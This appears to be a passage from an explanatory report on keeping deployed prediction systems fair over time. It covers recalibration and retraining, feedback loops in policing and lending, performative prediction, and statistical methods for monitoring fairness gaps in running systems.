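Organisations can correct a system after release by recalibrating it, which means adjusting its scores to match recent outcomes, or by retraining it on newer records. Most updates aim to restore accuracy across the whole population, which does not necessarily make the system fairer. A system in use also affects people's lives and the records about them, so its next version may learn from data that the current one helped to create.

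A drop in performance does not always mean that a model needs updating. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged was a true case. In February 2021 the rate fell abruptly to one in 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader range of patients, and among patients like those in the original group, the rate was still one in 22.

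### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed evidence on updating models, based on 1,739,666 surgical cases at American veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. Without using race as an input, the researchers trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter for ten years, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients.

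Each model ran in two versions, one frozen and one with an automatic detector that raised an alarm when predicted risks stopped matching actual outcomes across all patients. After an alarm, a testing procedure selected a correction to the scores, favoring small changes over large ones.

The frozen models became less accurate over the decade, and the accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Updating the models had a different effect for each outcome.

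| Outcome | Recalibrations | Accuracy gap between the sexes, frozen model | Same gap, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Grew | Grew less |
| Readmission | 6 | Grew | Stayed near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Grew | Grew about as much |

The readmission model's fairness gaps between Black and white patients stayed stable with or without updates. The pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients in the 2013 test data. It then lost accuracy for both groups, but faster for Black patients, so this gap presumably closed before another opened in favor of white patients. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

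When an outcome is rare, accuracy is a poor guide to which group is worse off. In 2013 the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, yet among patients who went on to develop pneumonia, the share it flagged was about 18 points lower for women. With so few women, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 34 points. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the model flagged people who stayed well. Similarly, updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy, but the share of readmitted patients it flagged fell below the 2013 level.

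Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, followed yet another pattern. The frozen pneumonia model stayed about as well calibrated for women but got worse for men. This narrowed the gap between them, but as with the pedestrian detector in fog, the smaller gap was not an improvement. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which kept the gap near its original size.

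Davis and colleagues think men probably gained more because they made up most of the cases (1,580,989, compared with 158,677 for women). As a simplified example, suppose 91% of patients are men, and the model begins to overstate men's risk by 2 percentage points while its estimates for women stay correct. The average error is 0.91 × 2, or 1.82 points. If the hospital subtracts 1.82 points from every score, the error for men shrinks to 0.18 points, but the model now understates women's risk by 1.82 points.

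If the model instead overstates only women's risk by 2 points, the average error is 0.09 × 2, or 0.18 points. A detector that monitors the average may never raise an alarm. If it does, subtracting 0.18 points from everyone's risk still leaves women's risk overstated by 1.82 points. The women in the study did not fare as badly as in this example, but the arithmetic applies whenever one correction is used for groups of very different sizes.

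A single correction also leaves patients in the same order of risk, because it adds or subtracts the same amount for each of them. If the model has become worse at predicting which Black patients will develop pneumonia, the correction can change how many of them it flags, but only retraining or new inputs can make it better at picking the right ones.

Correcting each group separately avoids the problem of unequal group sizes. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), recalibration by group cut the gap in selection rates by 2.6 percentage points on average without worsening the model's ranking of applicants. The test simulated a recession, so it is weak evidence about real lenders. The method may raise the same legal problem as other corrections that use group membership.

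The veterans' study was exploratory. The researchers tested many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they partly made up for this with a strict significance threshold. They also measured only predictions, so it is unknown whether the gaps affected any patient's care.

### Which records to retrain on

Developers who retrain a model have to decide how much past data to keep. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies using glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours.

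The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. At each step, they either left the first model unchanged or retrained it on the latest batch, on a random sample of all earlier batches, or on all earlier data. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample | All past data |
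|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues found that, for every attribute, retraining on all past data produced smaller gaps than no retraining. On average, retraining on the latest batch gave the smallest gap between the sexes, and it gave a larger gap than no retraining only for age. These averages contradict their conclusion that this policy consistently widened disparities.

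The random sample from the whole history was about as large as an average batch, but it produced a more accurate model than the latest batch did, and smaller gaps for every attribute except sex. The advantage probably came from variety, because the sample included more patients, and from more periods, than a single batch did. Developers who discard old records because conditions have changed may therefore lose the few examples they had of a small group.

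Retraining can also change individual predictions without changing overall accuracy. Up to 7% of predictions switched between high risk and low risk from one version to the next. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of children from higher-income households. Each dataset had fewer than 200 patients, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, a family whose child moves in and out of the high-risk group has reason to distrust the system, and measuring fairness gaps would not reveal this problem.

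### Separating the update from the change around it

An organisation that measures a fairness gap before and after an update may credit the update with a change that would have happened anyway. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare the updated model with the frozen one on the same labelled cases. If the gap is now 6 points with the updated model and 9 points with the frozen one, the update has reduced it by 3 points, even if the gap was 4 points a year ago. They add that anyone claiming an update reduced a disparity should set a margin for what counts as a reduction and report results for each group.

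Property valuation is a real-world example, because assessors often leave values fixed for some time while the market moves. Suppose two homes in different neighbourhoods are each valued at $200,000, and prices then rise 10% in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second. The unchanged valuations are now 91% and 77% of what the homes would sell for, so the first home is overvalued relative to the second. *Fairness Drift* (2026) finds that relative price movements alone can predict the direction of this kind of drift.

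The timing of a new valuation model therefore affects how much good it seems to do. In the South suburbs, one of the areas in the study, the market had already reduced the disparity before the next reassessment, which was part of what a reform might have achieved. *Fairness Drift* concludes that a study of a single deployment cannot separate the quality of the algorithm from the state of the market.

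### Patrols that create their own evidence

House prices move for reasons that have little to do with the valuation model. In other cases, the system's own decisions determine what the next version learns. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically how this can happen when software uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

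Their model is an urn full of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day has three steps:

1. The software draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that district and puts the ball back.
2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability that depends on the district's true crime rate.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

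Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 balls for the first and 40 for the second, perhaps because police used to patrol the first more heavily. Let *r* be the chance that a patrol finds a crime. The chance of adding a ball is 0.6*r* for the first district and 0.4*r* for the second. The next recorded crime therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the first district, and that district's expected share of the records stays at 60% however long the process runs.

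More data will not reveal the mistake, because the police record crime only where they patrol. Lenders and employers have a similar problem, since they see outcomes only for the people they select. In any one city, the share will fluctuate at first and then settle, usually between 50% and 70% in this example. If the process starts with only six and four balls, early luck matters more, and the typical departure from 60% is about three times as large.

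When the true crime rates differ, the records also end up in the wrong proportions. The district with more crime gets more patrols because it has more records, and each patrol there is also more likely to find something. If the first district has twice as much crime as the second, it should have two thirds of the records. Starting with 60 records to the second district's 40, it would have about 90% of them by the time the urn held 2,400 balls, and its share would keep rising towards 100%.

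If the second district has twice as much crime, the records at first correct the original mistake. The second district's share climbs from 40%, reaches the correct two thirds after about 540 records, and then keeps climbing.

When crime rates differ only slightly, one district takes much longer to dominate the records. If the first district has only 10% more crime than the second, it would have about 70% of the records when the urn held 8,600 balls, although its correct share is 52%. For a real police force, the persistence of the original error may therefore matter more than one district's eventual dominance.

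Ensign and colleagues propose discounting crimes from places where the software was already likely to send police. When a patrol finds a crime, the software adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. In the 60–40 city with equal crime, the chance of adding a ball is 0.6 × *r* × 0.4 for the first district and 0.4 × *r* × 0.6 for the second, which are equal. New records therefore arrive equally from both districts, and after 900 of them the first district's expected share has dropped to 51%. If one district has twice as much crime, new records arrive at two to one, matching the difference in crime.

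Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the patrols are, but in the model they cannot remove it without such a correction. The correction works only if a patrol's finds reflect the true crime rate. If officers in one district arrest people for things they would ignore in the other, the urn will settle on the wrong proportions even after discounting.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

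Patrols in the urn model change only what the police record, but a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts "performative" in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank charges an applicant high interest because it expects her to default. The interest makes her more likely to default, which seems to confirm the forecast.

Training usually aims to minimise error on a fixed set of data. When using a model changes the data, there are two different goals. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data will not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a lower error on the data that the other model's use would produce.

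Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, using mathematics that can also describe loans to two groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay if the bank made no forecasts. Once the bank acts on its forecasts, each group's repayment rate moves further from 50% by a quarter of the gap between its forecast and 50%.

| | Forecast repayment rates | Actual repayment rates |
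|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% and 40% | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| After one retraining | 62.5% and 37.5% | 63.1% and 36.9% |
| Stable model | 63.3% and 36.7% | 63.3% and 36.7% |

Retraining the stable model does not change it. A quarter of the 26.7-point difference between the groups exists only because the bank acts on the model's forecasts. An auditor who compared those forecasts with outcomes would not detect this, because the model is perfectly calibrated.

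The optimal model in this example is worse for equality. It forecasts repayment rates of 70% and 30%, which produce actual rates of 65% and 35%. These forecasts are not calibrated, but their average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. A bank that sought only to reduce its prediction error would therefore have a reason to widen the gap between the groups' repayment rates.

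Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if ε < γ / β. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how strongly that movement alters the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. Roughly, people's circumstances must not change too much in response to the model. If they do, retraining can go back and forth forever. In one example, an event fails to happen whenever its forecast probability is above one half and happens whenever the forecast is below one half, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

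According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that search for a stable model can in some cases settle on the model with the highest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method meant to protect small groups. It repeatedly retrains the model for a bad case instead of the average, so that good results for the majority cannot make up for poor results in an under-represented group.

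Some forecasts lead to actions that make them wrong, especially in medicine. Suppose a hospital's model gives certain patients a 40% risk of readmission, and visits from a nurse cut it to 20%. The records now show a 20% readmission rate for these patients. A model retrained on those records may rate their risk too low for them to qualify for visits, and their readmissions will go back up. If the nurses mostly visit patients who live near the hospital, the error will affect those patients and not others. Davis, Walsh and Matheny list this problem among the open questions in maintaining clinical models and call for updating methods that account for the effects of treatment.

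### Fairness rules with delayed effects

Feedback also complicates the remedies for bias. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. In the paper's simulation, borrowers gain 75 points on their credit score if they repay a loan and lose 150 if they default. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds.

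The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Some applicants with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would benefit from loans the bank refuses them. Lowering the bank's threshold helps these applicants, but lowering it too far gives loans to people who will probably be hurt by them.

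Take a group of 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

| Share of the group receiving loans | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | 70% | +12 points |
| 80% | 50% | −3 points |

Without a fairness rule, the bank would lend to 20% of this group. A rule that raised the share to 40% would help the group, but one that raised it to 80% would lower its average credit score. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for how the change in average score depends on the share of the group that receives loans. The curve rises as long as new borrowers are likely enough to repay, then falls.

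The researchers applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, treating 18% of the population as Black and 82% as white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. White applicants were the large majority, so the bank lost less profit by equalising approval rates through lending to more Black applicants than it would have by turning away white ones.

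Neither equal true positive rates nor lending purely for profit caused such harm in these data. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, even demographic parity did no harm, because the bank lent less to everyone. Liu and colleagues also proved that no criterion is always safest. Under some conditions, equal true positive rates would lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than if it lent purely for profit.

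These results apply to one kind of rule under particular conditions, and they depend on several assumptions. In the model, people who are refused loans keep the same credit scores on average. The model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare by credit score alone, so a loan that paid for a needed car counts as harm if it ended in default. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, its ordinary policy lends them too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

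In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) look for cases in which feedback favours fairness. They ask when a bank would have done better to give fairness more weight, taking into account how its decisions changed the applicants. For example, a bank might expect only to break even on a loan to an applicant. If she repays, her score rises and the next loan to her should be profitable. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time at no cost. The bank may therefore gain later from lending to her, even though it expected no profit from the first loan.

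Valdrighi and colleagues proved that this kind of gain can make a fairer policy better for both sides under a rule that protects the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Rules that equalise the groups may also reduce lending to the advantaged group, so the bank's gain on one group has to exceed its loss on the other. In tests on credit-score data, policies that gave fairness little weight turned out worse after deployment than policies that gave it more.

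The bank's gain can also be misleading. If the bank judges its policy by how many applicants it classifies correctly, its results may improve because people have become worse off, as in the example with two groups of borrowers. Defaults can lower some people's scores so far that they are easy to classify. To know whether its policy helps a group, a lender has to track the group's finances as well as its own errors.

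### People who learn from a biased system

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes, but the reviewers may absorb its bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

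The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". Other participants then judged each set, saw the model's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

The participants' first answers for each set, given before they saw the model's choice, also shifted toward "more sad". They chose it 49.9% of the time before they began working with the model, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

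The model exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the recorded answers, a model matches the most answers by always choosing the more common one. Training on hiring or medical records in which experts often disagree could have the same effect.

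A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. Participants who studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and those who then saw the second group's answers did not become more biased. Participants' bias also increased less when the researchers told them that the model's answers came from a person. An accurate model improved people's judgements.

Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of the loop, from people to a model and back to people. They did not train another model on the last group's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is a projection from that round. Judging faces at a glance also differs greatly from deciding whom to hire, although the researchers report similar learning in social judgements and with a widely used image generator.

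If recruiters learn from their screening software in this way, retraining it on their later decisions would be a poor way to correct it, because those decisions would reflect a version of its own bias. An employer could reduce this risk by having some recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, and retraining the software on those judgements.

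## Monitoring a running system for bias

A monitor is a procedure that estimates a fairness gap from a system's decisions while the system runs, so it can detect gaps that open after release. After each decision or batch of decisions, it updates the estimate and its margin of error. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should treat fairness as a limit that a changing system may break at any time, and keep estimating whether it has.

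### How many decisions a monitor needs

Suppose a screening program selects about 30% of applicants, and one group makes up 5% of them. For large samples, the margin at 95% confidence on the gap between the two groups' selection rates is about:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the selection rate, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of decisions on the two groups. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 340 decisions on the small group. One applicant in 20 belongs to that group, so the program must make about 6,800 decisions in all. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group, so extra decisions on the large group hardly reduce it.

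A 1-point margin requires 25 times as much data as a 5-point margin, or about 8,500 decisions on the small group and 170,000 in all. The company in the ICO's findings with around 10,000 applications a year would need about eight months of data for the 5-point margin and 17 years for the 1-point margin.

Measuring gaps in error rates takes even more data, because each rate is based on only some of the decisions. The true positive rate, for example, depends only on qualified applicants. If that rate is near 80% and 30% of applicants are qualified, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 260 qualified applicants from the small group, or about 17,000 applicants in all. If only 2% of people are true cases, as with pneumonia after surgery, the total rises to about 260,000 people. The monitor also has to wait for the outcomes, which may arrive late or never.

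Davis and colleagues studied surgical predictions at veterans' hospitals. In their 2013 test data, the false positive rate of their model for predicting death was 12.5 percentage points lower for women than for men, with a confidence interval from 11.2 to 13.8. The estimated true positive rate was 8.6 points higher for women, with an interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The second estimate is much less certain because the data included thousands of women who survived but probably fewer than 30 who died.

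### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the program is fair. If an employer runs it on new data every month and the program stays fair, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95% after five years. Retesting all the accumulated data each month also raises the risk, but more slowly.

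In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of repeating an ordinary test on real datasets. First, they tested each new batch at the same significance level. In a few cases this detected bias sooner than their own method, but only with a false alarm rate of about half or more. Second, they halved the significance level for every batch, starting at 2.5%. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% as long as conditions are stable, but by the tenth batch the level is about 0.005%, so the test would need extremely strong evidence to detect bias.

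### Betting that the system is unfair

The method that Chugg and colleagues recommend replaces the repeated test with a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the program favours one group. At each step, the auditor takes one decision from each group and updates the sceptic's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(*D*₀ − *D*₁)]

*D*₀ is 1 if the program selected the applicant from the first group and 0 otherwise, and *D*₁ is the same for the second group. The bet, λ, is a number between −1 and 1 that the sceptic must choose before seeing the two decisions. A positive bet gains if the program selects only the first applicant and loses if it selects only the second. The table shows five pairs with λ fixed at 0.2.

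| Pair | First group | Second group | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Rejected | Rejected | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Selected | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The auditor raises the alarm when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. Reaching that threshold would take 17 pairs, even if every pair had the same result as the first.

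If the program selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. A player in a fair game who cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. If the chance were higher, she could come out ahead on average by stopping when she reached 20 times her starting money, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

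How quickly the sceptic's wealth grows depends on the gap between the selection rates and on her bet, λ. If the program selects 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, she gains on 32% of pairs and loses on 12%. Her wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 95 pairs with λ at 0.2. But if the selection rates are 31% and 29%, the same bet is too large and her wealth typically shrinks, because a 20% gain does not make up for a 20% loss. A positive bet is also useless if the program favours the second group. Chugg and colleagues therefore recalculate λ after each pair from the earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

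They prove that the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most on the order of (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap therefore makes detection take roughly four times as long. With selection rates near 30% and the best possible fixed bet, detection takes about 250 pairs for a 10-point gap, 1,000 for a 5-point gap and 25,000 for a 1-point gap. A test that must learn its bet from the data will take longer. Cutting α from 5% to 1% for greater certainty raises the threshold from 20 to 100, which requires only about 50% more pairs.

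Real applicants do not arrive in pairs. When one group is larger, the auditor can wait for a decision on the smaller group and compare it with the average decision on the larger group since the last bet. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, this reduces the number of decisions on that group needed to detect a 5-point gap from 1,000 to about 540. Reaching that number takes roughly 11,000 decisions in all, or just over a year for the employer with 10,000 applications a year.

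Few organisations would act on a gap of a tenth of a point, so Chugg and colleagues also allow for a tolerance. The sceptic plays two games, one for each direction of bias, and loses a little on every pair unless the gap exceeds the tolerance. The alarm threshold doubles to 40 because there are two chances of a false alarm. The detection delay depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. A tolerance of 4 points makes a 6-point gap take roughly nine times as long to detect, about as long as a 2-point gap takes with no tolerance.

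An auditor can compare several groups in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Six groups need five games, and the threshold in each rises to 100. Equalized odds takes at least two games, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) describes a newer betting test that can check equalized odds directly, by testing whether a program's predictions carry any information about group once the true outcome is known. Earlier tests of this kind required the auditor to know some of the probabilities in advance, but this one can estimate them as the data arrive.

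On the real datasets, betting almost always raised the alarm soonest for a given rate of false alarms. It also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. In that experiment, the batch test with the halved levels sometimes exceeded its false alarm limit because it assumes that the data do not change.

The betting test can still miss a gap that opens and then closes, and a long fair period may delay an alarm. With a fixed bet of 0.2, 1,000 pairs at equal selection rates of 30% would typically shrink the sceptic's wealth to about 0.0002, and she would have to recover that loss before the test could raise an alarm. Adjusting the bet avoids most of the loss. However, the proof bounds the total time to an alarm only up to a constant factor, so it does not guarantee that the test will detect bias as quickly in the tenth year as in the first.

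### Running estimates with an error bound

A betting test shows that a gap exists but does not measure its size. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that give an interval estimate of the gap after every event. The paper models the system and the people it serves as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In the lending example, the chain moves from an applicant's group to the bank's decision and then, if the bank lends, to repayment or default. The monitor estimates the unknown probabilities by counting events.

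To estimate a demographic parity gap, the monitor matches the first applicant from one group with the first from the other, the second with the second, and so on. It subtracts one decision from the other in each pair and averages the results. If the monitor can observe every state, the margin after *t* pairs is:

margin = √[(2/*t*) × ln(2/δ)]

Here δ is the acceptable chance of error. This margin is pointwise, meaning that at any one moment the interval has at least a 1 − δ chance of containing the true gap. Someone who watches the monitor for years needs a stronger guarantee, as Henzinger and colleagues show with a fair coin. A pointwise monitor of the coin has at least a 95% chance of being right at each toss, but if the tosses go on forever, it is certain to exclude the true value at some point.

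A uniform margin gives a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true gap, so it has to be wider than a margin that gives a 95% chance for each interval separately. The table applies the formulas of Henzinger and colleagues to a demographic parity gap, with δ at 5%.

| Pairs of decisions | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±8.6 points | ±18.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±2.7 points | ±6.2 points |
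| 100,000 | ±0.9 points | ±2.0 points |

The pointwise and uniform margins are both wider than those from the usual large-sample formula because they hold for any selection rates and any number of pairs. A regulator who will check the interval only once, on a date fixed in advance, can use the pointwise margin. An employer who checks it repeatedly and will act whenever it excludes zero needs the uniform margin.

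Computing power rarely limits monitoring. On a 2017 laptop, the monitors averaged 13 to 54 millionths of a second per event and stored 15 to 46 numbers.

The problem is much harder when some states are hidden, for example when the monitor observes an applicant's group and the bank's decision but not her credit score. A series of approvals might then reflect a temporary run of strong applicants. If one group does better in good years and the other in bad years, a monitor that has observed only good years will be wrong about the long run, however many decisions it has counted. The monitor therefore needs an upper limit on the chain's mixing time, roughly how long the chain takes to settle into its long-run pattern.

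Henzinger and colleagues tested such a monitor on a simulated lender with 171 hidden states and a very cautious limit on the mixing time. Reducing the margin on the demographic parity gap from 100 points to 10 would have taken about a trillion observations, or more than 2,700 years at a million observations a day. They also tried a simpler measure, which takes the share of all events that were approvals for each group and finds the difference. This needed about four billion observations, or 11 years at the same pace. Most updates were fast, but the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

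A tighter limit on the mixing time makes the interval much narrower. In a smaller example, the researchers replaced a cautious limit of 205 steps with one of 7.45, which by their formula makes the interval about five times narrower for the same data. However, justifying the tighter limit requires enough knowledge of the process.

### Old data and sliding windows

These monitors assume that the probabilities in the chain never change. If they do, old data can hide a new gap. Suppose a 10-point gap opens after a monitor has counted 100,000 pairs with no gap. After another 20,000 pairs, the average gap is only 1.7 points, which is within the uniform margin.

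One remedy is to use only recent decisions, but choosing how many is hard. With the last 100 decisions on a group, a selection rate near 30% has a margin of about 9 points, so a 5-point fall could be chance. With the last 1,000, the margin is about 3 points, but the measured rate changes slowly. If the true rate falls by 10 points, the measured rate falls by only 1 point over the next 100 decisions.

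Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length of the window to the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast conditions change. It works in three steps:

1. Add each new observation to the window.
2. Divide the window into an older and a newer part at various points, and compare the two averages.
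3. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, drop the older part and report a change.

While conditions are stable, the window grows and the estimate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent data. The user still has to set the highest acceptable chance of a false cut. A strict limit prevents most false alarms but requires more evidence, and so more time, to detect a real change. The limit applies to each check separately, like a pointwise margin, so a limit of 0.2% allows an average of up to 20 false cuts in 10,000 checks.

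Tosi and Theobald report in *OPTWIN* that even the best change detectors still have high false positive rates. Detectors can also be too slow when data arrive very quickly. In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues found bottlenecks in Adwin and developed versions that divide the work among several processors.

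Davis and colleagues monitored their surgical models with a version of the automatic detector Adwin that reacted only when calibration errors across all patients grew. After each alarm, they used the cases left in the detector's window to correct the model.

Adwin could also monitor a fairness gap directly if its input were the difference within each pair of decisions, one from each of two groups. New pairs would arrive only as often as decisions about the smaller group. At the employer with 10,000 applications a year, a group that makes up 5% of applicants would supply about ten decisions a week.

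### From an alarm to a response

Many organisations use simpler tools or none. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two popular free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at only one point in time. A widely cited checklist for machine-learning systems has seven monitoring tests, none of which covers fairness. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does monitor live data, recalculating the fairness measures for each scheduled period and sending an alert if a measure's confidence interval lies outside an allowed range.

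Judging each period separately can miss a small gap that persists. Suppose the employer allows a gap of up to 5 points and measures gaps of 7, 6, 8 and 7 points over four months, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Every interval overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alert. The 2026 paper proposes a monitor based on CUSUM, an old method from quality control, which adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds 5 points. The running total is 2, 3, 6 and then 8 points. With an alarm threshold of 5, the monitor would raise an alarm in the third month. A lower threshold would detect the gap sooner but produce more false alarms.

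Newer tools make it easier to follow a running system. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for decisions such as lending and hiring. Users can write a fairness criterion as a short formula, and the monitor plots the values behind the result as decisions arrive.

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what to do about it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes a shop whose records show a sudden fall in page visits by younger customers. A marketing campaign aimed at older people might have changed the mix of visitors for a few weeks, in which case the shop can wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger people behave, in which case the shop's model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format might have corrupted the records, in which case retraining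 on them would make the model worse. Choosing among these explanations requires information that the monitor does not receive, such as the marketing calendar and the error logs.

Leest and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, which sets in when badly chosen thresholds produce too many alarms. Staff who have investigated twenty harmless changes may not look closely at the next one. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) proposes judging whether the accumulated evidence justifies intervening, instead of reacting to the size of the gap alone. On standard fairness datasets, this approach replaced many immediate interventions with further monitoring or data collection. That would save effort where the gaps are due to chance, but evidence about small groups accumulates slowly, so they would wait longest for a real gap to be fixed.

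Other researchers want software to correct a gap without waiting for staff. A "shield" tracks the running totals and overrides some decisions to keep the gap within limits. The shields in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) keep a sequence of decisions fair with high probability in the short term and guarantee fairness in the long run. An override may be hard to justify to the person it affects, since an applicant could be rejected because of how the program treated earlier applicants.

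### What can be monitored under which assumptions

*Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) examines what a monitor can establish when conditions may change. It models a group's chance of selection as a coin whose probability of heads can change from one toss to the next. The demographic parity gap between two groups is then the difference between their coins' probabilities of heads.

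Counting is enough to measure the gap between groups in past decisions, no matter what has changed. But estimating how likely the program is to select members of each group now, or in the future, requires an assumption about how those chances change over time.

| Assumption about the chances | What the monitor also needs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The gap in decisions so far |
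| They never change | Nothing | The present gap and any future gap |
| They follow a Markov chain with visible states | The current state | The present gap and the gap a set number of steps ahead |
| They follow a Markov chain with hidden states | A limit on the mixing time, and a chain already in its long-run pattern | The long-run gap |
| Each result shifts them by a known amount | The size of each shift | The present gap and the average gap so far |

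The last case could describe a lender that becomes slightly more cautious after each loan it grants. The monitor subtracts the accumulated shift from each result and averages what remains to estimate the lender's initial chance of granting a loan, then adds the shift back to get the current chance. This works only if somebody knows how much each loan changes the lender's behaviour, which is unlikely unless the system has explicit rules for such changes.

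No monitor can give a useful guarantee about the long run without some assumption. One program might always select two groups at the same rate, while another does so for the first million decisions and then never selects anyone from the second group. The data from those million decisions can't distinguish the two programs. Waiting for two million decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a program could change after three million. Cano and colleagues make this argument with a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss and heads afterwards.

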